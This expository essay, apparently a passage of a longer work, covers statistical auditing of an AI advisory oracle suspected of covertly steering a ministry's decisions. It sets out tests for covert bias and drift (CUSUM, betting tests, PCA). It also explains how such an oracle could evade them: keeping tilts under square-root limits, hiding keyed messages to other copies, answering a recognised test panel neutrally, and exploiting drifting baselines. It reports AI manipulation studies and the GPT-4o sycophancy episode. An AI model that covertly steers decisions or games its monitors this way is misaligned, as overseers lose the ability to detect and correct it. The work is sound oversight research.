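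The auditor has to choose the labels and specify the suspected bias before looking at the answers. Someone who looks for an aim after reading the answers will find one that fits almost any history.

If the oracle really does choose according to $p$, each answer yields on average

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

nats. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two equally likely answers and a tilt to 55%, it is $0.55 \ln 1.1 + 0.45 \ln 0.9$, or about 0.005 nats. The table shows how many answers it takes, on average, to move an auditor from even odds to 100 to 1.

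| How often the oracle gives the labelled answer (reference: 50%) | Evidence per answer, in nats | Answers needed for 100 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 23,000 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 920 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 230 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 35 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 7 |

With a tilt to 55%, about half of all histories of 920 answers would by chance fall short of an odds factor of 100, and the auditor would need about 2,600 answers for a 95% chance of reaching it. The risk of a false alarm is easier to control. If the oracle's choices follow the reference distribution, the expected value of the odds factor is exactly 1, so the chance of a factor of 100 or more is at most 1%.

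A tilt of a given size is also hardest to detect when the choice is evenly balanced. If an answer's reference frequency is 10%, a tilt to 15% takes about 380 answers to produce evidence of 100 to 1, while a tilt from 50% to 55% takes about 920.

### The square-root rule

An oracle that knows about the test can keep its tilt small. Suppose it gives the labelled answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \delta$ instead of $\tfrac12$. For small $\delta$, the divergence is approximately $2\delta^2$, so $n$ answers yield about $2n\delta^2$ nats. To keep the expected evidence below 100 to 1, the oracle needs

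$$2n\delta^2 < \ln 100, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\delta < \sqrt{\frac{n \ln 100}{2}} \approx 1.5\sqrt{n}.$$

The left-hand side of the last inequality, $n\delta$, is the number of answers the oracle shifts towards its aim. It can shift about 48 answers in 1,000 (4.8%), about 150 in 10,000 (1.5%), and about 1,500 in a million (0.15%). With a longer history, the oracle can therefore shift more answers but a smaller share of them.

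An oracle that used its full allowance would still risk detection. In 10,000 even choices, the number of labelled answers typically varies by about 50 between innocent histories. An excess of 150 would occur by luck in only about one history in 800, and many auditors would investigate it. A cautious oracle might limit itself to an excess of 50, which an innocent oracle surpasses about one time in six.

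The same rule appears in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material such as photographs. A steganographic system is perfect if the altered material follows exactly the same distribution as the original, and imperfect otherwise. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) gives the rule of thumb that the amount an imperfect system can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of material, while for a perfect system it grows in proportion. In the oracle's case, the square root arises because doubling the number of shifted answers in a history of fixed length quadruples the evidence. The oracle therefore needs a history four times as long to shift twice as many answers at the same risk.

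*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that imperfect systems are the realistic case for complex material such as digital media, because neither the person hiding the message nor the person looking for it knows the true distribution exactly. The auditor doesn't know the true distribution exactly either.

### Where the reference distribution comes from

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the reference distribution. In practice it is the hardest part of the test to supply, and errors in it matter more as the history grows. Suppose an honest oracle gives the labelled answer 52% of the time because that answer is, on the whole, slightly better. An auditor who assumes 50% and tests for a tilt to 52% will collect about 8 nats of evidence from 10,000 answers, or odds of 3,000 to 1 against an oracle that did nothing wrong. The auditor's error in the average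 reference frequency therefore has to be smaller than the tilt being tested for.

One source for the reference distribution is the oracle itself. The auditor can reset a copy so that it has no memory of the earlier questions, then ask it the same question many times with the same background information. If the live oracle recommended fewer inspections in 300 cases out of 400, and reset copies do so half the time, then something in the history has influenced the live answers. But if the oracle's aim came from training, the copies share it, so the reference distribution has the same tilt as the live answers and the test can't detect it.

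Reruns can also show that a choice is suspiciously regular. If an oracle were indifferent between two answers, ten reruns would all agree with probability $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.2%. Among 1,000 such questions, about two would produce ten identical reruns by chance. If 300 did, the oracle would not be choosing at random.

It could still be honest, though. An operator can set a language model to always pick its most probable next word, and then nearly all reruns agree whatever the question. Models also have strong habits that serve no apparent purpose. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports experiments in which models chose between products. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, favoured the first product listed by 90 percentage points, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku disfavoured it by 35. When the products were more closely matched, order affected the choices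 of 13 of 17 models, which usually preferred the product they saw second. Order had a 4-point effect on human participants, which was not statistically significant.

A habit like this could easily look like corruption. If the ministry lists bidders alphabetically and its oracle favours whichever comes first, a firm called Abbott will win far more than its share of close contests. The auditor can test for this by shuffling the list. Other habits are harder to distinguish from a deliberate aim. An honest oracle that leans towards cheap options will often recommend fewer inspections, because inspections cost money. To tell thrift from a wish to avoid scrutiny, the auditor needs questions where the two would lead to different answers, such as whether to replace an expensive consultant's report with a cheaper and stricter in-house check.

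Human choices are a poor reference for similar reasons. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) found that AI agents chose less distinctive and less diverse films, books and podcasts than 348 people did. An innocent model would therefore probably look too regular by a human standard.

An earlier version of the oracle is a useful comparison if the auditor suspects a recent change, such as an update that a supplier might have influenced. But a difference between the versions could also mean that the new one is better informed, and a preference both versions share won't show up.

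The same problem arises with other developers' models. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what kind of company to start. The prompts didn't mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, with an average rank of 1.23 when it did. The rate for individual models ranged from 57% to 86%. If an auditor compared one of these models with the other ten, a strong preference for AI would look normal. Trabelsi and colleagues did not test whether 75% was too high, because they saw no defensible reference for how often a model should recommend AI.

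The researchers did measure the preference on narrower questions. They asked the models to estimate salaries and compared the estimates with US government records. The models overestimated pay by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. All 11 models erred in the same direction. The researchers also changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to a matching AI-related one, and kept the occupation, place, industry and year the same. The new title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the recorded salaries for the AI jobs were only 2.7% higher.

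Swapping labels is probably the auditor's best tool, because it doesn't require an outside opinion about how often each answer should appear. If two bids are equally good, the auditor can exchange the bidders' names and ask again. An oracle that judges only the bids will choose the same bid both times, while one that favours a firm will choose whichever bid carries that firm's name. The method works only for features that the auditor can exchange without changing the merits. It can't test a choice between "inspect every year" and "inspect every three years", because swapping those would change the question.

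### Choices that look random to every efficient test

Even with a perfect reference distribution, an auditor could not detect every kind of selection. Cachin (1998), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the search for hidden messages as a hypothesis test between innocent and altered material, and measured security by the relative entropy between their distributions. This is the same quantity as the auditor's evidence per answer, but computed over the whole record. Cachin (2000) adds that this relative entropy limits what any detector can achieve.

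Pinsker's inequality limits how well any test can detect a selecting oracle. If the whole history contains $D$ nats of expected evidence, the chance of flagging a selecting oracle can exceed the chance of flagging an innocent one by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. An oracle that shifts 10 of 10,000 50-50 choices produces about 0.02 nats, which limits the difference to about ten percentage points.

If the relative entropy is zero, no test works, and Cachin showed that systems can achieve this when the innocent material meets certain conditions. Later work allows a difference that is too hard to find. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that secure steganography is possible if one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate these functions quickly but cannot feasibly reverse them, and most modern cryptography assumes they exist. In the journal version, Hopper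 and colleagues showed that secure steganography requires both one-way functions and the ability to sample from the innocent distribution.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, proved a version for language models. They wanted to let developers recognise their own models' text, and had no interest in steering anyone. Let $M$ be the original model and $W_k$ a version whose choices depend on a secret key $k$. A tester $T$ may put any questions to both systems, and may choose each question in the light of earlier answers. The scheme is undetectable if, for every tester that runs in a practical amount of time,

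$$\left|\Pr[T^{M,M} = 1] - \Pr[T^{M,W_k} = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The two terms are the probabilities that the tester raises an alarm when it compares the original with itself and with the keyed version. The right-hand side shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/\lambda$, where the security parameter $\lambda$ sets the length of the key. Christ and colleagues proved that every language model has an undetectable scheme of this kind if one-way functions exist. Someone with the key can recognise the marked text if the model used enough randomness to write it, and the amount needed grows in proportion to $\lambda\sqrt{L}$ for a text of length $L$. If a model has only one possible response to a question, any change to that response is detectable.

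More than one technique achieves this result. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) obtains undetectability from a different assumption, that certain systems of equations containing errors are hard to solve. It also notes that any scheme that distorts the model's output distribution is detectable. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, adds that undetectability can hold only against testers with limited computing power.

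These theorems give us less reason to hope that an oracle's distribution will be too complicated for the oracle to imitate exactly. Someone who hides a message in a photograph has to guess how innocent photographs vary. But a language model computes the probability of each word before choosing it, so a scheme for hiding messages that is built into the model can match its normal behaviour exactly.

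But the theorems protect hidden messages much better than they protect steering. Counting how often the oracle gives the labelled answer is a quick test, so an undetectable scheme cannot change that count by more than a negligible amount. *SoK* makes the same point about quality, since any efficient measure of quality that gave different results for the two systems would be a detector. The same reasoning applies to harm. If the auditor can compute from the record how dependent the ministry has become on one supplier, undetectable selection cannot make it more dependent, on average, than neutral choice would.

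An oracle could undetectably use the ministry's 1,000 choices to send a message to someone who has the key, such as another copy of the oracle. The harm would then come from what the recipient does. The oracle could also serve an aim whose success no efficient test can detect from the record. Even if the oracle uses no cryptography, an auditor who cannot tell which answers serve the aim cannot count them.

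### How far selection moves people

Because slight tilts are so hard to detect, it matters whether they have much effect. No experiment described here tested a tilt of one or two percentage points over thousands of answers, but several tested much stronger steering and give some idea of how people respond when a system favours one option.

The best-known experiments concern search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five of them, with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Participants stated which election candidate they preferred, used a mock search engine whose ranking favoured one candidate, and then stated their preference again. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, puts the shift at 20% to 80%.

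In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig showed that these figures exaggerate the effect. In one of the early experiments, a ranking that favoured candidate A raised A's support from 8 to 22 people in a group of 34, and a ranking that favoured candidate B raised B's from 23 to 24 in another group of 34. Epstein and Robertson's measure adds the two gains and divides by the 31 people who supported the favoured candidates at the start, which gives 48%. But a real search engine would favour only one candidate, so it could produce only one of these gains. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%.

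The Indian experiment was the most realistic because it took place just before a real election and the participants knew the candidates. Zweig calculates that the rankings in that experiment moved between 2% and 4% of participants to the favoured candidate. The 20% figure leaves out people who moved away from the favoured candidate, and the 80% figure comes from one subgroup among many. Zweig's arithmetic is right, but the remaining effect is still large enough to decide a close election.

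Later experiments extended the finding beyond elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. Support for the view the search results favoured rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. These percentages again combine both directions of bias. On artificial intelligence, the favoured views gained 31 supporters among 246 people, or about 13%. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, which covers 3,600 people in 39 countries, an alert about the bias reduced the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results for the two sides eliminated the shift.

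Participants may have been moved by which results they read rather than by the order of the results. In most of these experiments, the first page contained mainly results for one side, so participants who stopped there read mostly that side's case. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) showed 364 people with mild opinions ten results, always five for and five against, and varied only the order. Opinions changed by about the same amount whether the order was mixed or put one side first. The study was too small to detect a small effect of order, so there may still be one. The result suggests that which considerations an oracle mentions matters more than their order.

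Conversation gives a system more ways to steer people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants. They rated four options in a hypothetical financial or emotional dilemma, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One tried to help the user, and another had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option. In the financial dilemmas, participants shifted to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving a third agent a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference.

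That trial is weak evidence about selection among acceptable answers, because the options it promoted included a nonexistent product and a habit of self-blame, which a competent reviewer would have rejected. A shopping experiment tests this selection more directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Most of the sponsored books would have been good recommendations. Without any influence, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

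| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
| --- | --- |
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Placement alone did little, and the difference between the search engine and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant. Persuasion roughly tripled the share of sponsored choices, yet only 22% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, 15% did. Adding caveats to unsponsored books and describing them flatly were the tactics most closely associated with success, although Salvi and colleagues did not vary the tactics experimentally. A reviewer reading one such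 description would find it lukewarm but acceptable. The experiment covered a single session and a cheap product, so it cannot show how people would respond over months or when more was at stake.

### Slight tilts and large decisions

An auditor who knew which books were sponsored could easily detect steering this strong. Random assignment sets the reference frequency at exactly 20%. A rate of 61.2% therefore yields about 0.40 nats of evidence per conversation, so a dozen purchases would be enough to favor steering by 100 to 1. Even the chatbot that hid its intent would be detectable after about 40. Individual shoppers miss the pattern because each sees only one conversation.

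Suppose the chatbot used its full persuasive power in only one conversation in a hundred and was neutral in the rest. The share of sponsored choices would rise from 20% to about 20.4%. An auditor who looked only at purchases would need about 87,000 conversations to reach 100 to 1. By then the chatbot would have sold about 360 extra sponsored books, a trivial distortion for a bookseller with 87,000 customers. When the stakes are spread evenly over many answers, a tilt too small to detect usually has too little effect to worry about.

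The square-root rule limits how many answers an oracle can shift, but not how much depends on each one. Three recommendations left the ministry with one supplier, few inspections and no modelling staff. They would yield odds of only 8 to 1, even if the auditor had picked out those three questions in advance, and the auditor could not detect them among 10,000 other answers.

The auditor should test the most important questions separately. But if there are 50 of them, each with two equally likely answers, the oracle can still shift about ten before the expected evidence reaches 100 to 1. That is a fifth of the ministry's most important decisions, compared with 1.5% of the answers in a history of 10,000.

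## Detecting gradual and coordinated drift

A count of how often an oracle gives a labelled answer ignores the order of the answers. Suppose the ministry's oracle is neutral for 900 answers, giving the answer that weakens oversight half the time, and then gives it 60% of the time for the next 100. The share over the whole year is 51%, well within ordinary variation. An auditor who follows the answers in order has a better chance of noticing the change. The same approach can reveal coordinated drift, in which answers on many subjects change slightly over time and the changes all serve the same end.

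### Turning answers into numbers

The auditor must first give each answer a score. The score might measure slant, for example by rating from 0 to 1 how strict an inspection regime the answer recommends. It might measure confidence, using a stated probability or the strength of the wording. Or it might record the recommended option, as 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for any other.

Scores for contracts can't be compared directly with scores for traffic forecasts. The auditor therefore calculates the average and standard deviation for each type of question over a baseline period, and expresses every later score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for its type. If two answers are equally likely, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises one of them from 50% to 60%, which is too small a change to make any single answer look unusual.

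The scoring method must also stay the same. If a language model assigns the scores and its developer updates it in June, a jump in scores that month may come from the update rather than from a change in the oracle's answers. An auditor who has kept the original answers can rescore the whole history with the new version.

### The CUSUM procedure

The standard tool for detecting small, lasting shifts is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection.

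1. Choose the shift $\delta$ to look for, in standard deviations, and an alarm threshold $h$. Set a running total $G$ to zero.
2. Score the next answer and standardise the score to get $z$.
3. Replace $G$ with $\max(0,\; G + \delta z - \delta^2/2)$.
4. If $G$ exceeds $h$, raise an alarm. The shift probably began just after the last answer at which $G$ was zero. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the amount added in step 3 is the evidence for a shift, in nats. With $\delta = 0.2$, an average answer subtracts 0.02, an answer one standard deviation above average adds 0.18, and an answer one standard deviation below subtracts 0.22. Before a shift, the total tends to fall, but the reset keeps it near zero, so an oracle can't use months of neutral answers to offset a later shift. After a shift of 0.2, the total rises by 0.02 per answer on average.

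Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, give a rule for the threshold, $h = \ln \gamma$, which guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm. If the ministry will accept one false alarm per 10,000 answers, $h$ is 9.2 nats, and a shift of 0.2 takes about $9.2/0.02 = 460$ answers to detect, or five and a half months of the ministry's questions.

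This rule is very cautious. A threshold of 9.2 would really produce a false alarm only about once in 630,000 answers, according to a more exact approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, presents the formula, which in the units used here gives an average interval between false alarms of

$$\frac{e^{b} - b - 1}{\delta^2/2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166\,\delta.$$

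Replacing $b$ with $-b$ gives the average delay in detecting a shift of size $\delta$. By this formula, the auditor can lower the threshold to 5.1 nats, keep false alarms to one in 10,000 answers, and detect the shift after about 217 answers.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Answers needed, simple rule | Answers needed, Siegmund's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 460 | 217 |
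| 0.1 | 1,840 | 605 |
| 0.05 | 7,370 | 1,480 |

A different procedure would not shorten these delays much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. To detect a shift much faster, the auditor needs more informative scores.

The auditor also has to decide what to chart. A second total with the signs reversed catches drift in the other direction, but doubles the rate of false alarms. Fifty independent charts, each with one false alarm per 10,000 answers, would together produce one every 200 answers. Adding $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, to each threshold brings the combined rate back to roughly one per 10,000, but delays detecting a 0.2 shift by about 200 answers.

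### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, however well the oracle behaves. An auditor who intends to accuse a supplier of tampering may want a limit on the chance of *ever* raising one. A conventional test doesn't provide this, because its error rate holds only if the auditor fixes the number of answers in advance and tests once. An auditor who runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in a growing record has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

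Statisticians solve this by treating the test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with 1 unit and suspects that the oracle gives the labelled answer 60% of the time instead of 50%. The bettor's wealth is the same odds factor as in the test for neutral choice: each labelled answer multiplies it by 1.2 and each other answer by 0.8, which average 1 if the oracle is neutral. Any multiplier that is never negative, and that averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong, is an e-value. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains, multiplying successive e-values produces a test martingale, the running record of the bettor's wealth $W_n$. Ville's inequality then says that if nothing is wrong,

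$$P(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 1\%$, the auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. The auditor can check after every answer, stop at any time, or continue for another year, and the chance of a false alarm never exceeds 1%. The bettor may also change the size or subject of each bet based on earlier answers, as long as the bet is placed before the next answer arrives.

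This guarantee makes the test slow to detect a change that comes late. If the oracle is neutral for 1,000 answers, the bettor who kept backing 60% has about a billionth of a unit left. If the oracle then starts to tilt, the bettor needs about 1,240 more answers to recover the losses and reach 100. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) makes the general point that a test that eventually rejects may do so too late to be useful, and proposes betting strategies that take timing into account. Another remedy is to start a new bettor with every answer and add up the bettors' wealth. Like CUSUM, this limits how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever having one.

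Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied a betting test to language models in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Their method puts the same prompts to a certified model and to the version now in service. A scoring function rates each reply, and a small neural network, trained on earlier replies, bets on how the two sets of scores differ. They tried this on three open models whose safety training they had partly undone, with ten altered versions of each. For Meta's Llama 3, the test caught even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When the model had not changed, the false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit.

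Their test also has a tolerance setting, which lets a model change by a chosen amount without triggering an alarm. This is sensible for a developer who wants to improve a model, but an oracle could also use it to drift undetected.

An answer history is harder to test, because it is a single stream with no certified twin answering alongside. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a method for such streams. Before each new text arrives, the bettor proposes a function $f_t$ that should score higher after the suspected change. The return $r_t$ is the new text's score minus the average score of a fixed calibration set from before the change, and the total wealth is

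$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet and the 1 added to $M_{t-1}$ is the stake of a new bettor.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and these soon included whether a review mentioned ambiance. A fixed monitor built to track ambiance from the start detected the change more slowly, because the texts the researchers wrote to represent ambiance were a poor match for how the reviews actually changed. So an auditor who correctly suspects that an oracle is weakening oversight may still miss it if they use a poor method to score the oracle's answers for oversight.

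Zhou and colleagues also monitored clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, for 60 days before and after a known update. The monitors that learned what to look for again detected the update sooner than the fixed ones. The monitoring showed that clinicians were making fewer edits to restructure notes or remove irrelevant content, which agreed with what many of the hospital's rheumatologists reported. But Zhou and colleagues warn that a monitor may pick out something that merely accompanies the real cause, so experts still have to interpret an alarm.

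Other recent work addresses the cost of scoring. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), an automatic predictor scores every prompt, people label only a chosen few, and each label corrects the automatic average before the bettor uses it. An auditor could similarly score the whole history automatically and have people score occasional answers. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses e-values to estimate a model's performance while choosing which questions to ask next. It finds that if some questions are very unlikely to be chosen, the bettor must make smaller bets to keep the test valid. An auditor who rarely samples some subject would probably gather evidence more slowly.

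### Drift across many subjects

Pooling answers from many subjects can reveal a drift too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose the auditor has 900 answers, 30 in each of 30 subjects, and each answer has shifted by 0.1 standard deviations towards less oversight. Within one subject, the shift is about half a standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. The average of all 900 has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{900} = 0.033$, so the same shift is three standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a shift at least this large towards less oversight in about one history in 740.

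This calculation assumes that the answers vary independently. If every pair of answers had a correlation of only 0.01, say because they all drew on the same government forecast, the standard error would rise to 0.105. The shift would then be less than one standard error, too small for the auditor to distinguish from chance.

The auditor also had to know which direction to test. An auditor with no suspicion to start from would usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a table of scores varies most. Suppose the table has a score for each of 200 subjects in each of 50 weeks. If an oracle gradually came to favour one supplier across many subjects, the scores for those subjects would tend to move together, and PCA might identify the common factor behind them.

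However, PCA always finds some direction of greatest variation, even in pure noise. With 200 subjects and 50 weeks of unrelated scores, the top direction will appear to vary about nine times as much as a single subject does. A real factor has to stand out from this illusion. Statisticians study the problem with the spiked covariance model, in which the scores consist of independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ plus one or a few common factors. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) gives the threshold, which Jinho Baik and Jack Silverstein established. With $p$ subjects and $n$ periods, a factor shows up only if its variance $\theta$ satisfies

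$$\theta > \sigma^2 \sqrt{p/n}.$$

Here $\sqrt{200/50} = 2$, so the factor's variance, summed over all 200 subjects, must exceed twice the noise variance. If the factor affects the subjects equally, it has to move each by about 0.1 standard deviations. A steady drift would have to move every subject by a total of about 0.35 standard deviations over the year.

*Sparse PCA* (2024) explains that below the threshold, the direction PCA finds is almost unrelated to the true one. Above it, the match improves gradually. A formula in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a squared correlation between the two directions of 0.38 for a factor with twice the threshold variance and 0.63 for one with four times the threshold variance. These results apply to very large tables. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points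 out that for a table of fixed size, the probability of losing the true direction rises as the noise grows, with no sharp boundary.

Drift is much easier to detect when the auditor knows its direction in advance. PCA is useless for a factor exactly at the threshold, but an auditor who already suspected that factor could combine the 200 scores into one weekly index with the right weights. The variance of that index would be three times what noise alone would produce, an excess of about ten standard errors. An auditor who knew only the timing could still measure each subject's trend over the year and add up the squares of those trends. For a steady drift of this size, the total would be about five standard errors above what noise alone would produce.

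Either way, the auditor needs 10,000 scores, and the ministry takes ten years to ask that many questions. It is more practical to put a fixed panel of 200 questions to the oracle every week. But an oracle that recognised the panel could answer it neutrally and still steer the ministry in its other answers.

### Innocent causes of drift

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but honest answers change for many reasons, most obviously because the world has changed. If the government cuts the ministry's budget, a good adviser will recommend cheaper options on nearly every subject, including fewer inspections. PCA would find a strong common factor, the budget. The auditor can give the same questions and current documents to a copy of the oracle saved before the drift. If the copy also recommends fewer inspections, the new information probably explains the change.

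The developer may also have updated the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that customers who use a model through an API, an online connection to the developer's servers, mostly have no affordable way to monitor such updates. It proposes sending the same short prompt repeatedly, asking for a single token (a word or part of a word), and comparing the average log probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. This can reveal a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users with no special access to the model.

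These tests show when a model changed, but not whether the change did harm. The date can still help the auditor find the cause of a drift. If the drift began on the day of an update, the auditor can question the developer about it. If the model has not changed, the cause must be in the questions, the documents, the oracle's memory of earlier exchanges or its operator's instructions.

A change in the mix of questions can also look like a change in how the oracle answers. Suppose contract answers average 0.7 for leniency towards suppliers and staffing answers average 0.4. If contracts make up 30% of the questions one year and 70% the next, and staffing makes up the rest, the overall average rises from 0.49 to 0.61 even though the oracle answers each kind of question as before. Comparing scores separately for each kind of question removes this effect.

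But the oracle may have caused the change in the questions. After it recommended closing the modelling team, the ministry had more contracts to ask about. If the oracle did cause the change, adjusting for the mix of questions removes part of the effect the audit should find.

CUSUM also raises far too many false alarms when earlier answers influence later ones. A lenient answer in March may lead to a follow-up question that invites another lenient answer, so neighbouring scores resemble each other even when nothing has shifted. In Bourazas's example, a chart designed to raise one false alarm every 200 observations raises one every 38 when successive observations have a correlation of 0.5.

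The standard remedy is to predict each score from the previous one and chart only the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate, but it also hides part of any lasting upward shift, because the predictions rise with the scores. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.5, each answer provides a third as much evidence of a shift of 0.2 standard deviations as it would if the scores were uncorrelated, so the auditor needs about three times as many answers.

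### Baselines that move

A baseline goes out of date as the world changes, and auditors will be tempted to recalculate it from recent answers. This can hide a slow drift completely. Suppose the share of answers in which the oracle recommends the weaker form of oversight rises steadily from 50% to 100% over five years. If the auditor always compares new answers with the average of the last 250, the baseline lags by about 125 answers, or an eighth of a year, so it stays only 1.25 percentage points below the oracle's current tendency. A CUSUM chart set to detect a shift of ten points would produce only occasional false alarms during those five years. With the original baseline, it would probably raise an alarm within about a year.

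Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about small changes that escape notice because people adjust their proxies along the way. The tolerance in the test by Richter and colleagues can have the same effect. If an auditor approves each version because it is close enough to the last one, ten approved changes in the same direction can add up to a change the auditor would have rejected if it had been made all at once.

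A fixed baseline avoids this only if it is large enough. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration texts controlled false alarms well in their experiments, which looked for large changes. Thirty answers would be far too few to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, because the standard error of their average is about 0.18 standard deviations. Reducing that error to 0.02 takes 2,500 answers from before the drift began, and an oracle that has been slanted since its first day has no such answers.

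The ministry can reasonably keep two baselines, a recent one for detecting sudden changes and the original one for detecting slow ones. When a comparison with the original baseline triggers an alarm, officials should have to write down what changed in the world to justify the new level. Otherwise, each time they update the recent baseline, they accept a shift that nobody has examined.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

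The best-documented case of a shift across many subjects involved no hidden aim. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

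Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which are standard sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. None of the evaluations used in the release decision tracked sycophancy either, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had research under way on related problems. OpenAI released the update because of the good measurements, despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

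The failure was that nobody was tracking sycophancy, not that the statistical methods were too insensitive. A chart of it would probably have shown the change quickly. The A/B tests were misleading because people tend to like agreeable answers, so the fault raised the score. An auditor who treats user satisfaction as a sign that an oracle is working well would make the same mistake.

The cause also resembles a harmful combination of answers, but it involved changes to the training. OpenAI had combined several candidate improvements to memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy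 in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

The questions had also changed. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. A habit of agreeing does little damage when someone asks for a recipe but may do a lot when someone asks about stopping medication, and an average over all conversations would hide that difference.

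OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly partly because the change was large and sudden and a great many people were using the model. A ministry that asked four questions a day would have had no such warning if its oracle had become slightly more agreeable each month.

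OpenAI then changed its review process. It began adding sycophancy evaluations and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is proxy measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. With those announcements, outside auditors would know when to expect a jump in their charts.

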